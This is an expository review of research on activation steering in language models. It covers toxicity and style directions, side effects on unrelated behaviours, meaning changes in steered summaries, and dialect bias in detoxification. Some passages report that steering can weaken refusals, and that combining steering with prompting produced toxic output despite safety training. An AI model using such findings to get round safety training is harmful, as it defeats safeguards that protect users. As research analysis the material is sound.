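A classifier can sometimes detect a concept in a model's activations with high accuracy even though steering along the same direction has no effect. Billa trained linear classifiers that detected concepts in Gemma 2 2B with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers didn't change the output.

A classifier may detect toxicity from information that the rest of the model doesn't use in the same form. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the second is 3 for toxic texts and 0 for neutral ones. A classifier that looks at the second entry will always be right. But if the model's score for the word "coward" depends only on the first entry, changing the 3 to a 0 leaves "coward" as likely as before. In a real model, later layers might carry the second entry over into the first, so the effect of steering depends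 on what those layers do.

Billa's test for steerability builds on this. It applies the model's final word-scoring step to an activation from the middle of the model and checks whether the right answer scores highest. Billa tried it on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The share of right answers at a concept's best layer predicted how strongly steering could shift the output, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. For continents, the share was 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 77 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the share was below 0.05, and steering typically moved the probability by less than one point.

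Part of that correlation comes from concepts with a share of zero, which also have almost no steering effect. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 or more in three others. The correlation disappeared when Billa compared tasks that varied in format and number of answers.

Billa distinguishes three situations. If even a nonlinear program can't read the concept from a layer's activations, no steering method will work there. If a nonlinear program can read it but the model's own scoring step can't, adding a difference of means will fail, though a more complex method might succeed. If the scoring step can read it, adding the difference of means works. All five of Billa's main test tasks were in the second situation at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the layer many developers choose by default. Steering prompts about London toward "Paris"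 failed at that layer and worked nine layers later.

These tasks have one-word answers, so extending the result to toxicity is an inference. Swearing fits the pattern well, because the offence comes from a single word that the scoring step can identify. Contempt fits badly when no single word is toxic, as in "People like Reed should never have been let near a library." If Billa's account also applies to toxicity, a fixed direction should control swearing more easily than contempt, which would help explain why GloSS found directions and the ToxiGen experiment didn't. It also means that a failure to steer doesn't prove the model lacks the concept.

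### What else moves

Purity is easier to measure than completeness, since a researcher can steer one behaviour and test the others. Siu and colleagues did this with 17 datasets covering seven areas of behaviour. Their entanglement score is the root mean square of the unintended changes. If three other behaviours change by 1, 1 and 10 points, the score is

√((1 + 1 + 100) / 3) ≈ 5.8

The score gives large changes more weight than small ones and counts improvements the same as damage. It therefore measures how much other behaviours changed, but not whether those changes are a problem.

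Reasoning ability changed by less than 2 percent. Social behaviours, such as flattering users and prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. The most affected area changed by more than 10 percent on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5 percent in the other two models. Steering the Llama model to contradict its source text less also made it more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests, even with a condition that limited when the steering applied. Steering with a harmless-looking aim can therefore weaken unrelated safeguards.

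Siu and colleagues tested whether models agreed with ToxiGen's statements. When they made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, it also agreed with toxic statements much more often, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. The two behaviours seem to be linked in Llama but not in Qwen, so findings about a toxicity direction in one model may not hold in another. Some of the unintended change also comes from how a developer computes and applies a direction, rather than from the concept. In steering against bias, the ratio of intended to unintended change ranged from 8.70 for the best combination of method and model to below zero for the worst, where bias increased.

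Hiramatsu and colleagues broke such directions into components. They collected unsafe and safe replies, ran them through Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, matched each token's activation from the unsafe replies with its nearest neighbour from the safe ones, and took the difference. This gave many small difference vectors instead of one average. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a shared set. The set had 16 directions, and the network used about four at a time. They used a language model to compare steered and unsteered replies and infer what each direction did.

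The single "unsafe" direction combined several distinct themes. Depending on the model and layer, between four and seven themes passed the checks, including computer break-ins, explosives, propaganda, emotional manipulation and, in several cases, warnings that the subject was illegal, which appeared because unsafe requests often attract them. A developer who steered along the average would get a mixture of these themes. At one layer of Qwen, only a single theme remained, and the "unsafe" direction mostly produced talk of cyberattacks.

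Hiramatsu and colleagues measured the difference by steering replies to 128 ordinary instructions and checking how similar the added themes were from one reply to the next. At one layer of Llama, the average direction scored 0.19 and the separated directions 0.55. The separated directions were more consistent in seven of eight settings. The exception was the layer where the average direction had narrowed to the single theme of cyberattacks. Language models did the interpreting and also discarded overlapping directions, which accounts for part of the advantage. But the finding that the average direction is a mixture doesn't depend on how well each separated direction isolates a single theme.

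Duan and colleagues didn't split a toxicity direction, but the top words for their GloSS subspaces suggest a similar mix of concepts. In GPT-J, the second direction's top words include "males" and "females". In Mistral, the first direction has sexual terms next to "biological" and "actor". Removing those directions might affect how a model writes a biology lesson or a news report about rape. Duan and colleagues checked for damage by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose only from 7.49 to 7.95, but that measure would hardly detect such a loss. Perplexity was 9.7 when they removed the subspace from layer 3 of Mistral onward and 231.7 when they started at layer 2, so ordinary text evidently depends on the same directions at layer 2.

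Simai and colleagues prove that their networks could in principle remove a concept completely and keep everything else, if the concept is statistically independent of the rest. If it isn't, no method can do this, because the remaining content still reveals some of the concept. Suppose raters judge 60 percent of the accusations of corruption in a collection to be toxic, but only 1 percent of the notices about opening hours. Anyone who knows that a text is an accusation can then guess that it is probably toxic. To remove every trace of toxicity, a method would have to make accusations harder to recognise. Matched contrast pairs can balance the examples, but they can't undo associations that the model learned from billions of other sentences.

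### What a lower score shows

Lower toxicity after removing a direction does not by itself show that the model represents toxicity there, though researchers often draw that conclusion. The random-subspace control in the GloSS experiment rules out one alternative explanation, that any damage of the same size would lower the score, but several others remain.

The steering may have changed the words but not the attitude. This happened in two of the four examples that Singh, Xu and colleagues print. Given the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the unsteered Mistral model added "of" and a swear word. The steered model added "of it", followed by an attack on "experts" who say the economy is recovering. Detoxify's score fell from 0.93 to 0.0006, but the steered text is just as dismissive of the woman. Anyone who defines toxicity as disrespect would say that little had changed.

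In another example, the steering changed the subject. Given an opening that swore at someone for getting something, the unsteered model continued with a tattoo and more swearing, while the steered model continued with "a job in the service industry". The second continuation is milder because it is about something else, so it isn't evidence that the direction captures what makes language toxic.

If GPT-2's toxic direction ran from abuse to courtesy, reversing it should produce courteous words. When Duan and colleagues reversed it and read off the top words, they got fragments such as "orate", "onding" and "esp". The direction seems to track how likely swear words are, with everything else at the other end.

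Language models may still have a concept of toxicity. Larger models can explain why a courteous remark is cruel, which is better evidence of a concept than any score after steering. A lower toxicity score is good evidence that a direction affects the features a classifier responds to, but it doesn't show that the direction represents toxicity. To show that, a researcher would have to vary those features independently of whether the text is abusive.

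### What a direction would have to do to earn the name

The requirements Yu and colleagues set for truth are a reasonable start, but a direction for swear words could meet all of them. Four invented sentences about the library would better distinguish a direction for toxicity from one for swear words.

| Sentence | Is the writer being abusive? | What a swear-word direction registers | What a toxicity direction should register |
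|---|---|---|---|
| "Reed is a bloody coward." | Yes | High | High |
| "People like Reed are what's wrong with this town." | Yes, to most readers | Low | High |
| "Hale called Reed 'a bloody coward'." | No | High | Low |
| "Reed voted to close the library." | No | Low | Low |

The middle rows test whether a method responds to toxicity or only to vocabulary. Steering away from toxicity should soften the second sentence and leave the third unchanged. A method that does the reverse is filtering vocabulary. The third row is hard because the same words appear in the first, so the model has to represent who is speaking. This row matters most for summaries. Detoxify can't grade this test because it also penalises quoted swearing.

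A toxicity direction should also work on cases unlike the ones it came from. If a developer computes it from abuse of Muslims, it should also reduce abuse of women and disabled people. If it doesn't, the direction partly represents the topic of the examples. ToxiGen labels its statements by target group, so a researcher could compute a direction from all groups but one and test it on the group left out. The direction should also work across settings, softening real threats but leaving "I'll kill you" unchanged when one chess partner says it to another.

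Trying a toxicity direction in another language is a harder version of the same test, because translation changes the words but keeps most of the insult. Truth directions may transfer across languages. When Yu and colleagues let models answer freely, steering along these directions sometimes produced "Sí" or "Nein" instead of an English answer. If a toxicity direction found from English examples also reduced abuse in Hindi, it would probably capture more than English swear words, though Hindi speakers would still need to check the result.

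Passing all these tests would show that a direction captures toxicity as some group of raters understands it. Another group's ratings might give a different direction, and the angle between the two would reflect something about how the groups disagree. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks abuse of private people and the second tracks harsh words about officials. Ratings by Reed's supporters might give the direction (1, 1), and ratings by Hale's might give (1, 0). The angle between these directions is 45 degrees (cosine 0.71). The groups disagree about whether harsh words about officials count as toxic, so no value of α along either direction would give both what they want. If they differed only over how much abuse to tolerate, their directions would be parallel, and they could bargain over α.

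## Writing style as a direction

Writing style seems safer to steer than toxicity, because a change of style should leave the message unchanged. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) defines style as "how something is said rather than what is said" and compares it to a light filter that changes the phrasing but keeps the facts. The accuracy of this comparison depends on which part of style a developer steers.

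### Five parts of style

People use the word "style" for formality, reading level, tone, dialect and an individual author's manner. The contrast pairs below are invented.

| Part of style | A contrast pair | Can the content stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | "They're shutting the library." / "The council is closing the library." | Mostly, in short factual sentences |
| Reading level | "The council has a structural deficit." / "The council spends more than it takes in." | Partly: a structural deficit persists even in good years, and the simple version loses that |
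| Tone | "Sadly, the library closes on Friday." / "At last, the library closes on Friday." | The facts can, but the attitude can't |
| Dialect | "She be working at the library." / "She's working at the library." | Only if the translator knows the grammar |
| An author's manner | One of Hale's posts / a plain version of the same post | Hardly, because what Hale notices is part of the manner |

Developers often use another language model to write the pairs for formality. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 prompts that call for formal answers and a contrasting set that call for informal ones. This procedure doesn't hold the content constant. When they asked the steered model to introduce a building, the formal version described an "XYZ Tower" of more than 100 storeys, and the informal version described a bright yellow "Sunny Skies Building", with giggles and winks. The prompt didn't specify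 a building, and the style direction influenced which one the model described.

For reading level, Braun and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write a short fictional article and then summarise it twice, once in everyday words and once in advanced vocabulary. Both summaries are based on the same article, but they can include different facts from it.

To build pairs of sentences that differ only in dialect, someone has to translate from one dialect into the other, and the translation can change the meaning. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works there, so "she's working" is a mistranslation. A style direction computed from such mistranslated pairs would include a difference in meaning.

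Style is the hardest part of an author's writing to isolate. If a developer compares Hale's posts with other people's, the difference will include Hale's topics, such as libraries and councillors, as well as Hale's phrasing. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reduces this problem for scientific abstracts by comparing an author's abstract with one that the model writes about the same paper in its default style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) split an author's style into aspects. They asked a language model to rewrite a sample of the author's text with one aspect reversed, for example by making figurative phrases literal. GPT-4.1 then scored how much each aspect had changed. In 98.5 percent of the rewrites meant to change vocabulary, vocabulary changed more than any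 other aspect. The equivalent figure for tone was 93.5 percent. For the structure of the text it was only 25.5 percent, because reorganising an argument usually alters its wording and syntax too.

Some styles are much easier to steer than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 style preferences, none of them a dialect, on two small chat models. Formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest in both models, while rhyme and screenplay form were among the ten hardest. Formality affects nearly every word, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Many directions also had weaker effects on emails, and especially on summaries, than on general questions. Combining two directions lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the method and model.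 When four were combined, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. A developer therefore can't reproduce an author's style just by adding together directions for its parts.

### From style vectors to Causal-Steer

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, showed that a developer can compute a style direction from labelled texts without matching them in pairs. For each style, they averaged the model's activations on texts in that style and subtracted the average for texts in all the other styles. They did this for positive and negative restaurant reviews, for six emotions, and for Shakespeare's English against modern English, and used the resulting vectors to steer Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Recording the activations took at most eight hours per dataset, while an older approach, which trained a separate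 vector for each sentence, took at least 100 hours and worked less well. The new vectors had little effect on answers to factual questions with one correct answer, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and a much larger effect on answers to open-ended questions.

The vectors also captured the topics of the texts. When Konen and colleagues used the restaurant reviews to make answers more positive, the model described a typical family's day in 1980 as a great breakfast, lunch and dinner.

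Several of the same researchers later tested whether people notice the steering. Diallo and colleagues asked 190 people to rate texts from a newer model, a variant of Llama 3, steered at eight strengths. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80 and perceived anger from 0.91 to 3.10. Steering toward surprise had no useful effect. Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand, and a moderate strength best balanced emotion and comprehensibility. The participants rated those two qualities but not whether the facts had stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the comparison with a filter.

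Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, tackle the problem of leaking subjects by running the same text through two versions of a model. One is the original, and the other has a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, that they trained on texts in one style. For a formal text d, the difference is

Δv = (activation of the formally trained model on d) − (activation of the original model on d)

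Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks formality and the second tracks legal subjects. The formal texts are legal letters that average (2, 5), and the informal texts are football posts that average (0, 1). Subtracting the informal mean from the formal mean gives (2, 4), which points mostly toward legal subjects. The formally trained model turns the letters' activation into (3, 5.1), and an informally trained model turns the posts' activation into (−1, 1.1). Training therefore shifts the activations by (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Reversing the informal shift to (1, −0.1) and averaging it with the formal one gives (1, 0), which contains only formality.

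Real differences are noisier, so Wang, Yao and Chen keep only the few directions in which the differences vary most. They then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences, so that unusual texts count for less. They also train the adapter to give texts in the same style similar activations, whatever the subject. Otherwise, it might learn to write about law whenever it writes formally. The method produces an ordinary steering vector, and the developer can discard the adapters.

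GPT-4.1 scored the output from 1 to 10. Steering toward formality gave 8.61 with Causal-Steer and 6.83 with a version of CAA, the older method that averages over contrast pairs. Steering toward informality gave 2.22 and 2.30, respectively. The largest tests concerned conceptual complexity, meaning how advanced an explanation is. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Causal-Steer moved difficulty between 2.77 and 8.42, and the version of CAA moved it between 2.85 and 8.00. For 50 questions, three human judges compared answers from three methods without knowing which method had produced each answer. They picked Causal-Steer's answer as the best 65 percent of the time for complex explanations and 59 percent for simple ones. Causal-Steer also lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's toxicity score on Perspective from 0.18 to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

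Much of the strength comes from averaging activations over every token of the answer instead of using only the last one. Without it, the difficulty of complex explanations fell from 8.42 to 4.26. The difficulty fell only to 7.90 without the comparison of trained and original models, and to 8.24 without the special training objective.

The claim that parallel texts are unnecessary also rests on fewer experiments than it first appears. The formality and toxicity datasets both consisted of matched sentences, and GPT-4.1 wrote questions for them. In the experiment that best supports the claim, Wang and colleagues trained an adapter only on simple explanations, then reversed the resulting vector to get complex ones. Difficulty reached 8.40, almost the same as when they trained on both kinds of text.

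### What happened to steered summaries

Summaries are a useful test of style steering because a reader can compare them with the source. Braun and colleagues steered the sentiment, topic, reading difficulty and toxicity of summaries, using up to 100 contrast pairs for each property and strengths from −5 to 5. In most settings, the model summarised 250 texts. The table gives average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and a lower reading score means simpler text.

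| Property and target | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the target | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| More focus on a topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simpler reading level | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| More toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering at strength 2 changed sentiment much more than prompting did. For reading level, it did worse than steering at strength 1, and the scores varied widely between summaries, which suggests that some of the text had become incoherent. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It also matches steering in larger models, which people are most likely to use, so the case for steering alone is weakest there.

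Quality fell at different steering strengths for different properties. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summaries steered for sentiment kept their quality up to a strength of about 1.5 in either direction. Summaries steered toward toxicity deteriorated soon after 1, although they didn't become toxic until about 2, probably because of the model's safety training. Larger models kept their quality better under strong steering.

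Steering needed less strength when combined with a prompt. In Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by about half a point took a strength of 1.5 with steering alone and 0.5 with a matching prompt. Braun and colleagues consider the combination the best balance of control and quality. But it also made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model write toxic summaries at moderate strengths, without the collapse that steering alone had caused. Anyone who can download a model can combine the two methods, so safety training that resists each separately may still fail against both together.

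They also tried skipping the push whenever the activation was already further along the direction than the average example of the target. This reduced the damage but weakened the control. Steering had little effect on other properties, except that steering Qwen 32B toward toxicity made its summaries more negative. Steering for sentiment left toxicity unchanged. All these measurements were automatic scores, which can miss a small invented fact in a fluent summary.

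### When a change of style changes the claim

In one of the printed examples, changing the reading level also changed the meaning of the summary. In the neutral version, the president of the World Bank warns that the United States is five days from causing a global economic disaster unless it raises its debt limit. With steering and prompting toward complex language, the summary begins, "The United States is precipitating a global economic calamity". The conditional warning has become a present fact, which appears before any mention of who gave the warning. In the simple version, the disaster is "a big economic problem". Braun and colleagues say that the method preserved the core of the story. The gist did survive, but the versions differ on how certain and how severe the disaster is, which would matter to a reader deciding whether to sell government bonds.

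The same thing can happen when a writer makes an angry complaint formal. Suppose Hale writes to the council:

"You shut our library, you took a developer's money, and you hadn't the guts to face us. Forty kids did their homework in there."

A formal rewrite might read:

"I wish to express concern about the closure of the library, the appearance of a conflict of interest and the limited opportunity for consultation."

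The second version reduces the money Reed took to an appearance of conflict, turns Reed's cowardice into a procedural fault, and omits the children. A better rewrite could avoid these changes: "Councillor Reed voted to close the library after accepting money from a developer, and then refused to meet residents. Some forty children did their homework there." This is formal and keeps every fact, but it still doesn't express Hale's contempt, and Hale may have written mainly to express it.

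Philosophers have disagreed about whether such a loss is a loss of content. In an 1897 manuscript, the logician Gottlob Frege compared a sentence about a dog howling with the same sentence about a "cur". He held that both express the same thought, and that the contempt in "cur" colours the thought without affecting whether it is true. On that view, the better rewrite keeps the content of what Hale said. Nelson Goodman, in *The Status of Style* (1975), argued that style includes some of what is said as well as how it is said. If one historian writes about battles and another about social change, that choice of subject is part of each historian's style. On Goodman's view, a developer who steers toward an author's style while holding the content fixed leaves out part of that style.

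Frege's distinction is useful for judging a steered text, because losing an accusation is a worse failure than losing a sneer. But a style direction isn't built to separate meaning from tone. When Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca to define happiness and steered it toward Shakespeare's English, it wrote of the soul commending itself to the Lord. The modern version had no religion in it. Steering had brought in ideas from the plays and their world along with the old grammar. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) describes this mixing of style and meaning as a persistent limitation, particularly when the vectors come from naturally occurring text.

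Steering toward simplicity can also make an explanation false. With Causal-Steer, Llama 3.1 8B's scientific accuracy was 7.44 out of 10 for complex explanations and 4.06 for simple ones. Simplifying need not reduce accuracy that much, since a competing method scored 7.26 with answers that were only somewhat less simple, though also much shorter. In one example, Qwen's simple answer to whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time included the claim that a charge at rest has no direct effect on spacetime, which is wrong in general relativity, and then the claim that electromagnetic energy does curve it.

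Defenders of style steering can reply that editors change meaning in these ways every day. A newspaper editor cuts "hadn't the guts" from a letter, and a solicitor turns "you took a developer's money" into something easier to defend in court. Many writers want this help. Someone complaining in a second language may gladly give up some of the anger for a formal version that officials will take more seriously.

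The reply is convincing when the writer asks for the change and reads the result before sending it. It is less convincing for the summary of the quarrel, because Hale didn't ask for the summary and may never see it. A good editor also asks the writer about a change that affects the facts. A model steered by a fixed vector makes the change without detecting that it affects the facts, and it makes the same kind of change for every writer.

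### The style a model writes by default

A model writes in some style even without steering. Konen and colleagues needed a smaller push toward modern English than toward Shakespeare's, presumably because the model already wrote modern English. The researchers who compared authors' abstracts with the model's own called the model's version "neutral", but it was neutral only as the baseline for their measurements. If a model's default style resembles educated American English, the direction for an Indian scientist's style will include whatever is Indian about the prose as a departure from that default.

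A model may also judge people by how far their writing departs from standard English. Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) gave language models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The prompts did not state the writers' race. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of defendants who spoke African American English and 22.8 percent of those who spoke standard American English. When asked directly about African Americans, the models were much more positive. Training on human preferences had improved those direct answers without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

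Those models are now old, but later tests found related problems. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English judge replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replies to the less prestigious varieties were more often condescending or stereotyped. Stereotyping was a particular problem when the researchers asked the models to imitate the writer's variety, so steering toward a user's dialect isn't an obvious remedy. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found prejudice in every model they tested. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that telling a model someone speaks a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in that dialect.

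These experiments tested how models respond to dialect, and none involved steering, but they give a reason to check style directions for the same prejudice. If a model associates a dialect with low-status work, a direction computed from "professional" and "unprofessional" texts could push the dialect out of the output even if none of those texts contained it. That would add to the harm from toxicity classifiers that wrongly flag dialect. A developer could test for this by steering dialect texts toward professionalism and asking speakers of the dialect what changed.

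A default style can also spread to people's own writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, and gave some of them suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. With suggestions, the Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans' in phrasing and in how they described Indian customs. The Indian participants accepted more of the suggestions than the Americans did but saved less time, because they had to correct more.

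The suggestions were gentler than steering because people could reject any of them, but they still made the essays more alike. The experiment was short and doesn't show whether people's unaided writing changes over time. Some convergence is useful, since a shared formal style helps strangers understand one another. It does the most harm when the purpose of the writing is to convey detail, as in an account of a festival for people who don't celebrate it.

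### Writing like a living author

Steering toward one person's style is harder than steering toward formality, because the directions for different aspects of that style partly conflict. Tran and colleagues computed a separate direction for each aspect of an author's style. The directions had a large component in common, but once the researchers removed it, 60 percent of the pairs pointed partly against each other. If two aspects have the directions (3, 2) and (3, −2), their average is (3, 0), which keeps only what they share. Tran and colleagues therefore gave more weight to entries that were large for a given aspect and to aspects that broadly agreed with the rest. In a test on Reddit posts, their combined direction scored 0.485 for similarity to the author's style, compared with 0.055 for a single direction computed without separating the aspects.

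A high similarity score can result from copying. When Tran and colleagues asked a model to imitate a writing sample, it matched the author's style very well by reusing the author's wording. Their method copied far less. Human judges preferred its results to those of TinyStyler, a model trained for the task, in 114 of 185 comparisons that weren't ties. That lead is clear but modest, and it doesn't show that people who know the author would mistake the results for the author's own writing.

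Retraining a model on an author's books gives much more convincing imitations. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and language models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers retrained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, expert readers preferred the model's version, both for its writing and for its likeness to the author. Retraining typically cost $81 per author. Detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3 percent of those from the retrained models. The study did not test whether a model can sustain a style over a whole novel.

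Imitation without consent is not always wrong. Writers learn by copying other writers, parody depends on it, and copyright law generally protects an author's particular words rather than their style. Critics can answer that these customs developed when imitation took skill and time. A publisher that can get a passable imitation for $81 has less reason to pay the original author, even if every copy is honestly labeled. This argument about livelihoods is strongest when the developer trained the model on the author's own books without permission.

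Deception is a separate wrong, and the victim doesn't have to be famous. Konen and colleagues warned that style steering could help people produce realistic fake statements. Someone with a few dozen of Hale's posts could try to generate a message in Hale's voice admitting that the story about the developer's money was invented. A label would expose the deception, but the forger would have no reason to add one. Hale might use the same direction to draft a letter to the council, which would differ only in that Hale chose the words and agreed to sign them.

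## What detoxified models stop saying

Steering a model away from toxicity, or detoxifying it, can also stop it from writing harmless things. This often starts when a rater or classifier labels harmless texts as toxic. If a developer includes those texts in the toxic examples, whatever they share, such as a dialect or the word "gay", becomes part of the toxicity direction, and steering moves the model away from that too.

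In an invented model, the first entry of an activation tracks abuse and the second tracks African American English. A developer has 100 texts labelled toxic. Eighty are abusive texts in standard English, at (5, 0), and 20 are friendly texts in African American English that raters misjudged, at (0, 5). Their average is (4, 1). The neutral texts are all in standard English, at (0, 0), so the direction from toxic to neutral is (−4, −1). Adding it to a friendly message in the dialect gives

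(0, 5) + (−4, −1) = (−4, 4)

The message contained no abuse, but it has lost a fifth of its dialect. At twice the strength it would lose two fifths.

If the classifier that grades the output makes the same mistake, the lowest score will go to the setting that removes the most dialect.

### From labels to classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. Tweets that a separate program judged likely to be in African American English were more often labeled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.36).

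Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern. The first mislabeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the English typical of white users' tweets. For the second classifier's "abusive" label, the figures were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. The first classifier also missed more of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English (7.9 percent) than in African American English (1.1 percent).

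Sap and colleagues then tested whether context would change the labels. They had people rate 1,351 tweets, with different raters for each set of instructions. Raters given no extra information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. This fell to 33.1 percent when raters knew the likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment shows that the labels depend on context, but not which labels were right.

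Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) found a related problem when they ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Drag queens often trade mock insults, which linguists regard as friendly and a way to cope with hostility, while a white nationalist can express contempt for a whole race without swearing. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw had itself published an early example of the same weakness, in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

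### From classifiers to models

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested whether detoxification carries these errors into a model's own writing. The paper applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium, all based on the Civil Comments labels. PPLM, which changes the model's activations as it writes, was the closest to today's steering. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The model had become less likely to write either kind of tweet, but the drop was much larger for tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

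The perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English grew with the strength of detoxification. Before treatment, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English. With GeDi, which re-weights words with a second model, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting shown. No developer would ship a model in that state, but the gap also widened at weaker settings. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models strayed further from the topic when the tweet was in African American English.

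Xu and colleagues blame two problems with the labeled data. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities because it is aimed at them. The second problem would remain even if every label were correct. Part of the gap may also arise because the methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages, then trained new versions after removing the pages that Perspective scored above a toxicity limit. The strictest filter left only 22 percent of the pages. All the filtered versions were worse at predicting text than the original model. They worsened more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups,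 they worsened most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Once most of the remaining high scores are false alarms, a developer who lowers the average score further will mainly remove harmless text.

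Welbl and colleagues also proved that an average can hide such a loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If a filter lets through at least a share ε of every kind of text, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

ln(1/ε) / n

per token. A filter might block 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, so that ε is 0.01. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, which is a rise in perplexity of just under 5 percent, within the limit that the two studies of gated steering set. The proof covers filters that reject whole texts and not steering, but it shows why a small change in perplexity is poor evidence that a model can still write about everyone.

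### Whether newer systems do the same

Newer classifiers still wrongly flag the same kinds of speech. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Members of each community judged the posts. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then tested Perspective and eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, on the same posts. Agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur that some Black people have reclaimed.

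WildGuard, a free moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its makers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59 percent of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions. The general models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

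*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found similar problems. The services often flagged reclaimed slurs, neutral statements about minorities and counterspeech (speech that answers hate), but missed hate expressed without obvious keywords.

Newer language models also favour standard English in their own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the start of a tweet in African American English and two possible continuations, the models chose the one in the same dialect only 30 to 44 percent of the time. The researchers then computed a dialect direction from 7,000 pairs of tweets and steered toward it. Steering raised this share by 18 to 24 percentage points in every model and changed choices after standard English by no more than three points. Three native speakers, who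 didn't know which continuations were steered, judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the unsteered one in 10 percent.

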